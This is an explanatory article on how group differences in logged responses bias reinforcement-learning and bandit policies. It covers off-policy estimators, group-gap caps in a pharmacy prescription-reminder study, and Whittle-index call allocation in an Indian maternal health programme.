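# Demographic bias in logged engagement data used to train reinforcement learning policies

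## How response records become a policy, and where group differences enter

Demographic bias in logged engagement data arises when groups of people respond to a system at different rates and those differences shape what a later version of the system does for each group. Health services, benefit offices, social networks, advertisers and makers of chat assistants all record what the system did for each person and whether the person clicked, picked up the phone, listened or replied. Engineers then apply reinforcement learning, a family of methods for finding the actions that bring in the most reward, to these records and use the response as the reward. Women and men, or the young and the old, may respond at different rates for reasons that have little to do with how much they benefit, such as whether they share a phone.

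Some differences in response rates between groups do not change how the system treats anyone, but others can halve the benefit a group gets from it.

### From a log entry to a policy

A log entry records a person, an action and a response. Say a clinic texts a refill reminder to a 62-year-old on a Tuesday morning, and the patient taps the link. The entry holds the patient's features (age, time of day and whatever else the clinic stores), the action (the reminder) and a response of 1. If the patient had ignored the text, the response would have been 0. A group's response rate is the share of occasions on which its members give the response recorded as 1.

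A policy is a rule that chooses an action for each person or situation, sometimes at random with set probabilities. The logging policy is the one in use when the data were recorded, and the propensity is the probability with which it chose a given action for a given person. *Off-Policy Learning with Limited Supply* (Tanaka, Narita and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up, in which people arrive from some population, the logging policy draws an action for each of them, and the response depends on both the person and the action. The value of a policy is the average response it would receive from that population.

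Each entry records the response to only one action. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a website that records whether a visitor clicked on the ad it displayed, but not how the visitor would have responded to other ads. This is a contextual bandit problem, in which a system observes a person's features, chooses an action, observes a reward, and moves on to the next person. Contextual bandits are a one-step form of reinforcement learning because they leave out any effect of an action on later situations. Full reinforcement learning includes these effects, so it can in principle account for patients who tire of reminders.

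Clinics can rarely let a partly trained policy experiment on patients. Offline reinforcement learning avoids this by learning only from stored data. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) describe a process in which an earlier policy collects the data once, the new policy trains without interacting with the environment, and it is deployed only after training ends. Related terms are used more loosely. The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that "off-policy" methods often collect more data during training, and that "batch" learning can mean collecting data in rounds.

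The most direct way to turn a log into a policy is to train a reward model on the log to predict the reward an action would receive. In a chat assistant, the reward might be a heart reaction to an answer. For each person, the policy then takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

### Estimating a policy's value from old logs

Before launching a new policy, its operators want to know what response it would bring in. Estimating this from logs is off-policy evaluation, and the obstacle is that the logging policy took different actions from the ones the new policy would take. Inverse-propensity scoring deals with the mismatch by reweighting. If the logging policy sent message B to one patient in five, each response to B counts five times:

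V_IPS(π) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ( π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / p(aᵢ | xᵢ) ) · rᵢ

Here π is the new policy, V_IPS(π) is the estimate of its value, n is the number of log entries, and the sum Σᵢ runs over all of them. For entry i, xᵢ is the person's features, aᵢ is the action the system took, and rᵢ is the response. The denominator p(aᵢ | xᵢ) is the propensity. The numerator π(aᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the new policy would choose that action for that person, so an entry adds nothing to the sum if the new policy would never choose the logged action.

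If the propensities are correct, the estimate is right on average as long as there is overlap, meaning that the logging policy had a nonzero probability of taking any action the new policy might take. In practice, the logging policy must also have tried each relevant action on each group often enough for the responses to give a reliable estimate.

An alternative is to skip the weights and average the reward model's predictions for the actions the new policy would take. That estimate is steadier, but any error in the reward model goes straight into the answer. The doubly robust estimator starts from the predictions and corrects them with the log:

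V_DR(π) = (1/n) · Σᵢ { r̂(xᵢ, π) + ( π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / p(aᵢ | xᵢ) ) · ( rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ) ) }

Here r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ) is the reward model's prediction for the logged action, and r̂(xᵢ, π) is its average prediction over the actions the new policy might choose. The last bracket is the reward model's error on an observed response. "Doubly robust" means the estimate is right on average if either the reward model or the propensities are right.

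Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) showed in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* that when the reward model and the propensities are both somewhat wrong, the doubly robust estimator's bias is the average product of the reward model's error and the proportional error in the propensity. If the reward model is 10 points too high everywhere and the propensities are off by a tenth, the doubly robust estimate is off by 1 point, while the predictions alone would be off by 10. They also tested the estimators on nine public classification data sets, hiding every outcome except that of one randomly chosen label for each example. The predictions alone showed a large bias. Reweighting and the doubly robust estimator showed no bias, and the doubly robust estimates varied less.

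Either formula also works on the entries of a single group, and the difference between two groups' average rewards under the same policy is the group gap. An outreach programme for Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, could compare groups this way before launch. One of the definitions of fairness in *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data* (Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel, 2023) limits this gap to a chosen amount.

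### A difference that does no harm

Suppose a hypothetical clinic has equal numbers of younger and older patients. Younger patients answer message A 30% of the time and message B 20% of the time. Older patients answer A 15% of the time and B 5% of the time. The older group's response rate is 15 percentage points lower for both messages, but A is still the better message for both groups.

This holds generally. Carranza, Krishnamurthy and Athey (2022), in *Flexible and Efficient Contextual Bandits with Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Oracles*, split the expected reward into two pieces:

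f(x, a) = g(x, a) + h(x)

The term h(x) depends only on the person, while g(x, a) depends on both the person and the action. When the policy compares two actions for the same person, h(x) cancels, so the best action depends only on g, however large h is and however much it differs between groups. The remaining difference is uplift, the change in response that an action causes, as distinct from the level of response.

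The result appears in both mobile health and language modeling. Greenewald, Tewari and colleagues (2017), in *Action Centered Contextual Bandits*, needed it for HeartSteps, a phone app that suggests short walks, because how much people walk without a suggestion varies too much for any simple model. For language models, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that adding any function of the prompt to a reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. So if one group of chat users gives every answer fewer hearts by the same amount, the best answer to each of their prompts stays the same.

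In the clinic, the gap between groups under message A is 15 points, and any change of message that narrowed it would make someone worse off. A gap alone is therefore poor evidence that a policy treats a group badly.

The cancellation holds for true response rates, but careless estimation can undo it. Suppose younger patients answer either message 30% of the time and older patients 10%, so the choice of message makes no difference. The logging policy happened to send A to 80 of 100 younger patients and 20 of 100 older ones, and B to the rest. Message A gets 24 responses from younger patients and 2 from older ones, a response rate of 26%. Message B gets 6 and 8, a rate of 14%. A reward model that leaves out age would credit A with a 12-point advantage that does not exist. Weighting each entry by the inverse of its propensity brings both estimates back to 20%.

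Lin, Yang and Mo (2026), in *Action-Centered Causal Bandits for Budget-Constrained Promotion Targeting*, give the general form of this error for a system that fits a separate linear model to each action. The error can appear when the logging policy gave different actions to different kinds of people and the linear models cannot capture the shape of h(x). It disappears if the logging policy assigned actions without regard to the person.

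### Pooling

The situation is different when the better action depends on the group. For example, younger patients might still respond to A 30% of the time and to B 20% of the time, while older patients respond to A 5% of the time and to B 10% of the time.

| Policy | Younger patients | Older patients | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for everyone | 30% | 5% | 17.5% |
| B for everyone | 20% | 10% | 15% |
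| Each group's better message | 30% | 10% | 20% |

A policy that does not take age into account has to choose between the first two rows. It picks A, and older patients respond half as often as they would to B. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) calls this aggregation bias, which occurs when one model is used for groups in which the same inputs lead to different outcomes.

The result favors younger patients because the choice of message changes their response by 10 points, compared with 5 for older patients. *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) warns that a pooled model will work better for whichever subgroup supplies more of the data, but here the groups are equal in size. Message A would stay ahead until younger patients fell to a third of the total, so a group that reacts more strongly can determine the choice even when the other group is nearly twice its size.

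Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Fairness of Randomized Trials for Recommendation with Heterogeneous Demographics*, found a similar pattern in a toy simulation with five users and five items. A policy trained on selectively observed clicks collected 2,916 clicks, against 2,484 for one that assigned items at random. But two users did much worse under the trained policy, and the two worst-served users received 14% of all clicks, against 36% under random assignment. Total clicks alone would not have revealed this disparity.

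Deleting age from the records does not fix the problem in the clinic, which arises because the policy doesn't take age into account. Frauen and colleagues add that other variables often act as proxies for the deleted one, so the policy may discriminate anyway. Including age helps, but not reliably. Persson, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, point out that regularisation, a penalty on model complexity, can drop a group indicator from the model.

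A policy that can distinguish between people may still serve them unequally. In an experiment on income data in *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025), optimisation raised the average reward for both genders but widened the gap between them from 0.003 to 0.165.

### Scarce resources

So far, every patient could get the best message without taking anything from the others, but a clinic can make only a limited number of nurse phone calls. Suppose a call raises the recorded response rate from 40% to 55% among younger patients and from 10% to 20% among older ones, and the clinic can make 100 calls to a population of 100 younger and 100 older patients. Calling the younger patients yields 65 responses in total (55 from younger patients and 10 from older ones), while calling the older patients yields 60 (40 and 20). A policy that maximizes total responses therefore gives every call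 to the younger patients. This widens the gap between the groups from 30 percentage points with no calls to 45, whereas calling the older patients would have narrowed it to 20.

The constant offset still cancels under a budget, as Lin and colleagues at LinkedIn show. If a call took the younger group from 40% to 50% and the older group from 10% to 20%, a policy that ranked people by uplift would rank the groups equally. Many systems rank by the predicted level of response instead, and they would send every call to the younger group. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, a $100 credit adds 3 points among heavy users of job adverts, who would mostly have posted anyway, and 15 points among moderate users, who are easier to persuade. A ranking by response level would put the heavy users first, even though the credit has less effect on them.

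Reversing the ranking to serve the least responsive first does not work either. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analysed an experiment with over 53,000 students at the City University of New York, some of whom received texts and emails about renewing their financial aid. In 2017 the messages raised early filing by 6.4 percentage points, from a base of 37%. If the university could have contacted only some students, starting with those least likely to file would have done very badly. The best rule put students with a middling chance of filing first and those with a low chance last. Contacting half the students under this rule kept about 75% of the benefit of contacting all of them.

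Scarcity also makes the order of arrival matter. Tanaka and colleagues imagine three customers and three different discount coupons, with the same coupon being the most profitable for every customer. A policy that gives each arriving customer the best remaining coupon earns 420 on average, while the best allocation earns 540 because each coupon goes to the customer for whom it is unusually profitable.

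There is a reasonable case for giving all the calls to the younger patients if a response is worth the same to everyone who gives it. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) reports that targeting by estimated effect usually beats targeting by baseline risk, even for policy makers who dislike inequality, as long as the effects can be estimated reliably. The case for the allocation depends heavily on reliable estimates and on the recorded response being a fair measure of what the call achieved.

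### Lost responses

Older patients might prefer to phone the clinic rather than tap a link, and the clinic may not log those responses. If the log captures only half of older patients' responses, their recorded rise from 10% to 20% was really a rise from 20% to 40%, an uplift of 20 points against 15 for younger patients. The clinic wants to maximise responses, so its calls should have gone to the older patients. With these figures, older patients have the larger uplift whenever the log misses more than a third of their responses.

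The constant-offset result does not apply to incomplete recording, because a recording rate multiplies the response rate instead of subtracting from it. Losing a fixed 5 points with or without a call would leave the uplift unchanged, but losing half of all responses halves it. Within the older group, the ranking of actions stays the same because every rate is halved. The error matters when the policy weighs one group against another, as it does in the pooled choice between messages. If the older patients' recorded 5% and 10% were really 10% and 20%, A and B would tie at 20% in the pooled data, and there would be no reason to prefer A.

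More careful off-policy evaluation does not help either. Inverse-propensity weights correct for which actions the logging policy took, and the doubly robust estimator also corrects for errors in the reward model, but both use rᵢ as logged. Finding the missing half requires outside evidence, such as pharmacy or clinic records.

Research on missing data makes the worry plausible but doesn't establish how common the problem is. Wang and colleagues note that people tend to rate only what they like. In their small example, the observed clicks give a rate of 67%, though the true rate could be 33%. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) cites work finding that missing entries cluster in variables closely tied to protected groups, whose members may hesitate to disclose information that others could use against them. Both sources concern missing ratings or missing facts about people.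 An unrecorded response is harder to detect because it looks the same as a refusal in the log.

### Thin data

Suppose the clinic in the two-message example now fits a model for older patients alone. It has 1,000 entries for them, but the logging policy sent B in only 20 (2%). B's true response rate in this group is 10%, so two responses are expected, but about 40% of the time there will be one or none by chance. B then looks no better than A, which older patients answer 5% of the time, and the clinic would keep sending A without realizing it is the worse message.

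The estimators have the same weakness. At a propensity of 0.02, each trial of B carries a weight of 50, so one extra tap among the 1,000 entries moves the inverse-propensity estimate by 5 points, which is the entire true difference between the messages. In the variance formula that Dudík, Langford and Li derived for the doubly robust estimator, one term multiplies the reward model's squared error by (1 − p)/p, where p is the propensity. That factor is 1 when p is 0.5 and 49 when p is 0.02. A good reward model keeps the term small, but for an action the log hardly contains, the model's prediction probably comes from patients of another age, so the estimate again relies on pooling age groups.

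Some groups can also have little data overall. Persson and colleagues warn that fitting a separate model for each group relies on smaller and often noisier samples and requires enough overlap within every group, so it may introduce new errors while removing old ones. *Estimation Considerations in Contextual Bandits* (Dimakopoulou, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) describes how early data can be unrepresentative. For instance, the first people to sign up for an online course may differ from those who join later.

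### The policy writes the next log

Offline training uses a fixed data set, but few organisations train only once. They launch the policy, collect new entries and train again, so the launched policy becomes the logging policy for the next round. Dimakopoulou and colleagues make the related point that when a system learns as it operates, its current choices affect the bias and variance of its later estimates.

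If every patient in the clinic gets A, the new log contains no trials of B. The propensity of B is then zero, so there is no overlap, and no one could learn from the new data that older patients preferred B. Similarly, if the nurse calls only younger patients, the log stops holding any evidence about how calls affect older ones, and a mistake caused by lost responses becomes very hard to find.

People can also leave. Wang and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Hashimoto and others, describe how members of a badly served minority become more likely to quit, after which they provide no feedback. If older patients drop from half of the clinic's list to 40%, the average response rate rises to 20% for A but only to 16% for B. A's lead grows from 2.5 to 4 percentage points even though nobody's preferences have changed. The clinic's overall response rate also rises.

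Some deliberate randomness keeps the log usable. Greenewald and colleagues keep the probability of sending a suggestion between a fixed minimum and maximum, partly so that users don't face a monotonous routine. These limits also make it possible to separate the effect of a suggestion from the baseline. If the clinic sent B to a random tenth of its patients, the average response would fall from 17.5% to 17.25%, because the rate would drop by one percentage point among younger patients and rise by half a point among older patients. The extra entries would not help older patients if the next model pooled everyone again.

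## Prescription reminders: a gap between women and men that grows with optimisation

A gap similar to the one in the previous section's invented clinic appears in real pharmacy data. In *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits*, Yihong Guo and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University studied 320,120 records of messages reminding patients to collect a prescription. Each record contains 1,578 features of the patient, including gender, along with the sending time, which is one of 12 options, and the patient's response. They trained policies to choose the sending time, with a pickup as the reward.

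| Policy | Women's pickup rate | Men's pickup rate | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Optimised, no limit on the gap | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| Optimised, with a cap on the gap | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.04 |

Ordinary optimisation raised both rates above those in the log, by 7 percentage points for women and 4 for men. Since both groups gained, the wider gap is a problem only if men could have gained more. The last row suggests they could have, because the capped policy results in 20 more pickups per 1,000 men than ordinary optimisation, and 10 fewer per 1,000 women.

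That exchange is odd because, unless women made up more than two thirds of the patients, the capped policy also had the higher average pickup rate. A policy trained only to maximise that average should do at least as well as one that must also satisfy an extra condition. Sending a man's message at 6 p.m. doesn't take the slot from a woman, so a perfectly optimised policy with access to each patient's gender would already give men their best times, and no cap could improve on them. Unless the difference comes from rounding or estimation errors, the uncapped policy probably fell short of the best policy for men.

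It is also not entirely clear what the reward measures. Guo and colleagues define it as whether the patient picks up the prescription, but they also say the records contain "click responses" and call the results engagement rates. A click would be weaker evidence of benefit than a pickup, and even a pickup does not show that the patient took the medicine.

### How the cap changes the training

Write V_w(π) and V_m(π) for the average rewards of women and men under a policy π, and V(π) for the average over everyone. The capped problem is:

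maximise V(π) subject to |V_w(π) − V_m(π)| ≤ ε

Here ε is the largest gap the operator will accept. The operator could set it to the gap under the logging policy, which was 0.04 at the pharmacy, so that optimisation is not allowed to widen the gap.

The absolute value stands for two conditions, that women may not lead by more than ε and that men may not either. The next step gives each condition a multiplier, a number that is never negative and acts as a price for breaking the condition:

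L = V + λ[ε − (V_w − V_m)] + η[ε − (V_m − V_w)]

Training alternates between changing the policy to raise L and changing the multipliers to lower it. Suppose women lead by 0.07 and the cap is 0.04. The first bracket is −0.03, so λ goes up. The second is 0.11, so η falls to zero and stays there. If the gap did not move, a step size of 0.5 would raise λ by 0.015 each round, to 0.15 after ten. Once the gap drops below the cap, λ shrinks again.

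Collecting the terms in L shows what λ does to the policy. It subtracts from the value of women's rewards and adds to the value of men's. In the form that Guo and colleagues use, the weights are:

- 1 − λ + η for a woman's reward
- 1 + λ − η for a man's reward

At λ = 0.15 and η = 0, a woman's pickup counts as 0.85 and a man's as 1.15. (Strictly, the multipliers should be divided by each group's share of the patients, but with two equal groups this only changes the scale of λ and η.) Training then follows the policy gradient, the direction in which small changes to the policy raise the weighted reward fastest, so the method is called a group-constrained policy gradient. The method estimates the rewards with the doubly robust formula because a biased estimate of the gap would push the multipliers the wrong way.

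If λ rose above 1 while η stayed at zero, the weight on women's rewards would turn negative. At λ = 1.2, each pickup by a woman would count as −0.2, and training could raise the weighted total by finding times when women were least likely to collect their medicine. That would narrow the gap by harming women, whether or not it helped any man. Guo and colleagues warn about this and cap each multiplier at 0.5 in their experiments, which keeps the weights between 0.5 and 1.5. When both weights are positive, a policy that is worse than another for both groups also has a lower weighted total, so it cannot be the optimum.

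Positive weights have a limited effect, however, because halving the value of a woman's pickup at every sending time doesn't change which time is best for her. If the policy could choose separately for women and men, no positive weights would change its choices, and the gap could be narrowed only by giving women's pickups zero or negative weight. Reweighting therefore works only when there is a trade-off between the two groups. Here the trade-off most likely arises because one neural network chooses times for both, and after reweighting it fits men's records more closely and women's a little less closely. If so, a larger network or longer training might have achieved the 2-point gain for men without the 1-point loss for women. Either would be worth trying before imposing a cap.

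The same approach extends to more than two groups. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of groups, so the extended method finds the pair with the widest gap at each step and reweights only those two groups. In a test with three levels of education and a cap of 0.07, it cut the largest gap from 0.102 to 0.055, while the average reward fell from 0.515 to 0.488.

### Groups that start level

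Women already had the higher response rate in the pharmacy's log, so that result doesn't show whether optimisation can also create a gap between groups that start almost level. Guo and colleagues also ran experiments with nearly level groups, using three public data sets built for classification. To turn each data set into a bandit problem, they had a logging policy guess each person's label and recorded a reward of 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. They then used these rewards to train a policy to guess the labels.

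The Adult data are the largest of the three. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, trace them to the United States in 1994; the task is to predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000. The other two concern drug use (in four bands, by how recent it was) and students' final grades. These are the gaps when the logging policy guessed at random, starting with the income experiment from the previous section:

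| Data and groups | Gap in the log | Gap after optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, by gender | 0.003 | 0.165 |
| Adult, by race | 0.002 | 0.084 |
| Drug use, by gender | 0.021 | 0.089 |
| Drug use, by education | 0.006 | 0.086 |
| Students, by parents' education | 0.021 | 0.138 |

The groups start level because of the design. A random guess between two labels is right half the time for anyone, whatever their income, so response rates in the log can differ only by chance. The later gaps must come from something else.

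The paper's tables disagree about the two Adult rows. One assigns the 0.165 gap to race and the 0.084 gap to gender, while three others do the reverse. The larger gap is probably the one for gender, as shown above. *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting* (2023) reports high incomes for 9,918 of 32,650 men and 1,769 of 16,192 women. A rule that guessed "low" for everybody would therefore be right for 70% of men and 89% of women, a gap of 19 points. By race, it would be right for about 75% of white people and 85% of others, a gap of 10 points. The average reward also fits. The two groups in the 0.165 row score 0.902 and 0.737, and women make up a third of the data, so the average is 0.79, as reported, if women have the higher score, and would be 0.85 if men did.

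The always-low rule also shows that the gap arises because the best action in these data is easier to guess for women than for men. The rule treats everyone identically, whatever their features, yet it works much better for women. This difference in predictability doesn't show up under random guessing, but it will under any policy that learns to guess well.

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, give a general account of this. They split each group's prediction error into three parts:

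- noise, the error that would remain even for the best possible predictor with the available features
- bias, the error from a model that cannot fit the true pattern
- variance, the error from training on one limited sample rather than another

If the noise differs between two groups, even the best possible predictor leaves a gap between them. Closing that gap requires either more informative features or added bias or variance, which makes predictions worse for some people. In the Adult data, one method put the noise between 0.10 and 0.19 for men and between 0.04 and 0.07 for women.

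Noise probably doesn't fully explain the 0.165 gap. Chen and colleagues report error rates for a random forest, a standard classifier that averages many decision trees, which imply that it was right for about 80% of men, compared with 74% for the bandit policy. So the guesses for men could have been better, as also seems to have been true at the pharmacy. More data can also help. When the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap between women and men in missed high earners fell by 40%.

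Part of a group can also be worse off even when the group's average reward is higher. Women did better on average in the random forest's predictions, but it missed 45% of high-earning women and 39% of high-earning men. Among executives and managers, it missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. An operator who looked only at the average would conclude that men needed help. Deciding which of these gaps should count requires choosing a fairness criterion, which cannot be done by a training method.

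Capping the reward gap between groups can lower the reward for the group that is easier to predict. With a cap of 0.07, Guo and colleagues brought the gender gap on Adult down to 0.061, and the average reward stayed at about 0.80. Those figures imply a reward of at most about 0.84 for women, down from 0.90 and below the 0.89 they would get from a rule that guesses "low" for everyone. The average barely moved because men's reward rose to about 0.78, so a stable average is poor evidence that the cap leaves no group worse off.

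Optimisation can also narrow a gap. In another set of experiments, the logging policy chose one fixed action 90% of the time, which favoured some groups from the start. Ordinary optimisation then reduced the gap between education groups in the drug data from 0.131 to 0.072.

How much of this applies to prescription reminders is uncertain. Each person in the Adult data has one correct label, while many patients will collect their medicine no matter when the reminder arrives, and others never will. Women may have gained more because timing matters more to them, or because their best times were easier to predict. Their 4-point lead in the log doesn't explain either possibility, because a constant lead cancels out when measuring gains.

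### A stricter method, and the choice of a cap

Guo and colleagues compared their method with RobinHood, which Metevier and colleagues published in 2019. RobinHood calculates an upper bound on the gap that should hold with high probability. If the bound is under the cap, it scores a candidate policy by its reward. Otherwise it ignores the reward and scores the policy only by how low the bound is. These are some of the results with random logging:

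| Data and groups | Cap | No cap: reward (gap) | RobinHood: reward (gap) | Group-constrained gradient: reward (gap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use, by education | 0.03 | 0.526 (0.086) | 0.137 (0.024) | 0.521 (0.033) |
| Drug use, by education | 0.05 | 0.526 (0.086) | 0.501 (0.035) | 0.533 (0.036) |
| Drug use, by gender | 0.05 | 0.470 (0.081) | 0.509 (0.060) | 0.479 (0.044) |
| Adult, by gender | 0.07 | 0.792 (0.165) | 0.757 (0.083) | 0.801 (0.061) |
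| Students, by parents' education | 0.07 | 0.611 (0.138) | 0.507 (0.042) | 0.612 (0.049) |

RobinHood loses by a wide margin in the first row. Guo and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, since RobinHood requires near-certainty about a very small gap from a data set of only 1,876 people. But guessing at random among the four labels would have earned about 0.25 with almost no gap, and RobinHood scored below that in all six tests with a cap of 0.03. A plausible reason is that a policy that is nearly always wrong earns rewards close to zero for everyone. These rewards vary little, which tightens the bound, and once RobinHood stops counting the reward, nothing steers it away from such policies. With the cap at 0.05, most of the difference disappears.

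The group-constrained method earned a higher average reward than RobinHood in 28 of the paper's 33 comparisons. RobinHood did better in the other five, including all three tests on drug use by gender at a cap of 0.05. Neither method reliably kept the average gap within the cap. The gap exceeded it in 13 of the 33 tests for the group-constrained method and in 14 for RobinHood, sometimes by very little. Many of the differences in reward are smaller than the spread between repeated runs, so the small gains over the uncapped policy in the table are not proof that a cap improves the average reward.

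The operator needs some way to choose a cap, since a very tight one can lower rewards and a loose one has no effect. Guo and colleagues suggest training a policy for each of several caps, plus one with no cap, and estimating both groups' rewards under each. The operator then discards any policy if another gives one group a higher reward without giving the other a lower one. The remaining policies form the Pareto frontier, on which neither group can gain unless the other loses. From these, the operator picks the policy with the smallest gap between the groups. In the drug data, this method selected a cap of 0.03 when the logging policy chose at random and 0.05 when it was a mediocre trained model.

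At the pharmacy, the procedure would discard the old policy because both new policies did better for women and for men. It would then choose the capped policy over the uncapped one. This improves on comparing the gap alone, which was 0.04 under both the old policy and the capped one, so it could not distinguish them.

The last step can still choose a bad policy, because it ignores how much one group loses for the other's gain. Suppose a tighter cap produced pickup rates of 0.76 for women and 0.755 for men. That policy would be on the frontier, since men do slightly better than under any of the others, and it would have the smallest gap. The procedure would choose it over the policy with rates of 0.79 and 0.75, although women would lose 3 percentage points and men would gain only half a point. An operator could avoid this by deciding beforehand how large a loss is acceptable. The operator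 also needs to check the final choice on new records, because the smallest of several estimated gaps is likely to be small partly by chance.

### What the log can reveal about other sending times

The pharmacy pickup rates of 0.80 and 0.73 are estimates, because nobody sent messages at the times the new policies chose. In the classification data, by contrast, researchers know every person's true label, so they can score a new policy directly.

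Choosing the best of 12 estimates tends to make such figures too high. If a patient were equally likely to respond at all 12 times, and the reward model's predictions had independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest prediction would on average be about 3 points above the truth. If the predictions were noisier for women than for men, this could make the gap appear to grow. The doubly robust correction removes much of the error when it uses records not used in training, but only if the propensities are correct.

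The propensities are the weakest part of the pharmacy study. The pharmacy sent each message as soon as the medicine was available, and Guo and colleagues treat this as a proxy for a random logging policy. This is partly reasonable because patients do not choose exactly when an order is ready. But the timing depends on when they saw a doctor, what the doctor prescribed and how busy the pharmacy was. If urgent antibiotics tend to be ready in the late afternoon and routine refills in the morning, late-afternoon messages will appear to work well because people collect antibiotics sooner. The 1,578 features may capture some of these differences, and the accuracy of the estimates depends on how well they do so.

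Even if ready times were random, the log would still lack delayed messages. Suppose a prescription is ready at 10 a.m. and the policy sends its message at 6 p.m. Every 6 p.m. message in the log concerns medicine that had just become available, so the pharmacy had held none of them back for eight hours. During those hours the patient might have passed the pharmacy on the way home from work, or gone without a dose. If only the time of day affects the response, the logged 6 p.m. messages can be used to estimate how well the policy would work. If the delay matters too, the log has no overlap with the action the policy would take, and a larger log of the same kind would not help.

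The data therefore give reasonable support to the claim that pickup rates vary with when the medicine becomes ready and the message goes out, and that this pattern may differ between women and men. They give much less support to the claim that delaying messages would raise women's pickup rate to 0.80, or that a cap would bring men's to 0.75. They also cannot show how much a reminder helps compared with sending none, because every record includes a reminder.

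The pharmacy could settle most of this with a small experiment. Excluding messages about urgent medicines, it could delay a random tenth of its messages by a random amount of time and record the delay along with the pickup. It would then know the propensities, and its log would contain the delayed messages that a new policy would send.

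## Maternal health calls in India: when listening is the reward

ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit for maternal and child health, has too few health workers to call every woman it serves, like the invented clinic with too few nurses. This makes its problem harder than that of the pharmacy, which could delay one patient's message without taking anything from another. ARMMAN's mMitra programme phones pregnant women and new mothers every week with a recorded health message lasting a minute or two. About 22% of the women drop out within three months. A live call from a health worker can persuade a woman to keep listening, or fix a practical problem such as a badly timed message. *Expanding impact of mobile health programs* (Verma, Singh and colleagues, 2023) reported that about 20,000 women were joining each month and that health workers could make 1,000 live calls a week.

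A system called SAHELI chose who received those calls. Researchers from Google and Harvard built it with ARMMAN, which began using it in April 2022. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAHELI had benefited more than 350,000 mothers by the end of the project in 2025. The reward is 1 for any week in which a woman listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and 0 otherwise.

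The log records activity on a phone that the mother may not control. In a follow-up survey, 134 people remembered receiving a live call. When asked whether it had helped, four of them said they had not asked their wives. The log records a 1 if a husband listens and a 0 if he takes the phone to work, regardless of whether his wife wanted to hear the message.

### Ranking mothers by the value of a call

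SAHELI treats the choice of which mothers to call as a restless multi-armed bandit. The "arms" are the mothers, and "restless" means that a mother's state can change whether or not anyone calls her. She is either listening (state 1) or not listening (state 0). Four probabilities give her chance of listening next week from each state, with and without a call.

Finding the best schedule for thousands of mothers at once is computationally intractable, so SAHELI uses a shortcut that Peter Whittle proposed in 1988. In this method, the programme earns a hypothetical bonus for each week it does not call a particular mother. Her Whittle index is the smallest bonus at which calling her and not calling her would be equally good. Each week the health workers call the mothers with the highest indices.

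Take a mother who is not listening. Let p be her chance of listening next week without a call and p′ her chance with one. Once she is listening, let q be her chance of still listening a week later, and suppose a call makes no difference to that. V(1) and V(0) are the long-run values of the two states, and γ is a discount factor that makes later weeks count for less. Calling and not calling are equally good when

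m + γ[pV(1) + (1 − p)V(0)] = γ[p′V(1) + (1 − p′)V(0)]

so m = γ(p′ − p)[V(1) − V(0)]. A mother who is listening is worth 1 more this week than one who is not, and a fraction γ(q − p) of the advantage carries over to next week. Adding up all the weeks gives V(1) − V(0) = 1/(1 − γ(q − p)), and therefore

m = γ(p′ − p) / (1 − γ(q − p))

The top of the fraction contains the uplift from the call, and the bottom reflects how long the effect lasts. Here are three invented mothers, none of them currently listening, with γ = 0.9:

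| | Listens next week without a call | Listens next week after a call | Keeps listening once she has started | Whittle index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 10% | 40% | 90% | 0.96 |
| Bhavna | 10% | 40% | 50% | 0.42 |
| Charu | 60% | 90% | 90% | 0.37 |

A call raises each woman's chance of listening next week by 30 percentage points. Charu has the lowest index because she would probably start again without help, so ranking by the index avoids the mistake of ranking people by their level of response. Bhavna ranks well below Asha because Bhavna shares a phone with her husband and often misses a week. A call would have to raise Bhavna's chance of listening by 69 points to give her the same index as Asha. That ranking is correct if the aim is to maximise weeks of listening, but it also tends to put women with unreliable phone access lower on the list.

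Nobody knows these probabilities for a woman who has just enrolled. Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021), in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, estimated them from the records of 4,238 earlier participants. They sorted the women into 40 clusters by how they had listened when nobody called them, then trained a model to assign each new mother to a cluster from her enrolment details, including age, income, education and who owns the phone. All women in a cluster have the same estimated probabilities. If other women with Bhavna's background often lost access to their phones, she could get a low index even if her own access was reliable.

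Data on the effect of calls were especially scarce. Some clusters contained no usable records of calls, so the researchers filled in the missing probabilities with a rule of thumb.

### What the calls achieved

In 2021, Mate and colleagues tested the index on 23,003 women, randomly divided into three groups. One group received no calls initiated by ARMMAN. In the second, health workers called women in order of enrolment, a method known as round robin. In the third, they called the women with the highest Whittle indices. Each of these last two groups received about 225 calls a week for seven weeks, enough to reach a fifth of its members.

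Listening fell in all three groups. For each week, the researchers counted how many fewer women were listening than at the start, then added up these shortfalls, so the unit is one woman not listening for one week. The total was 1,944 in the group without calls. Calls assigned by Whittle index reduced it by 622, or 32%, while round-robin calls reduced it by 101.

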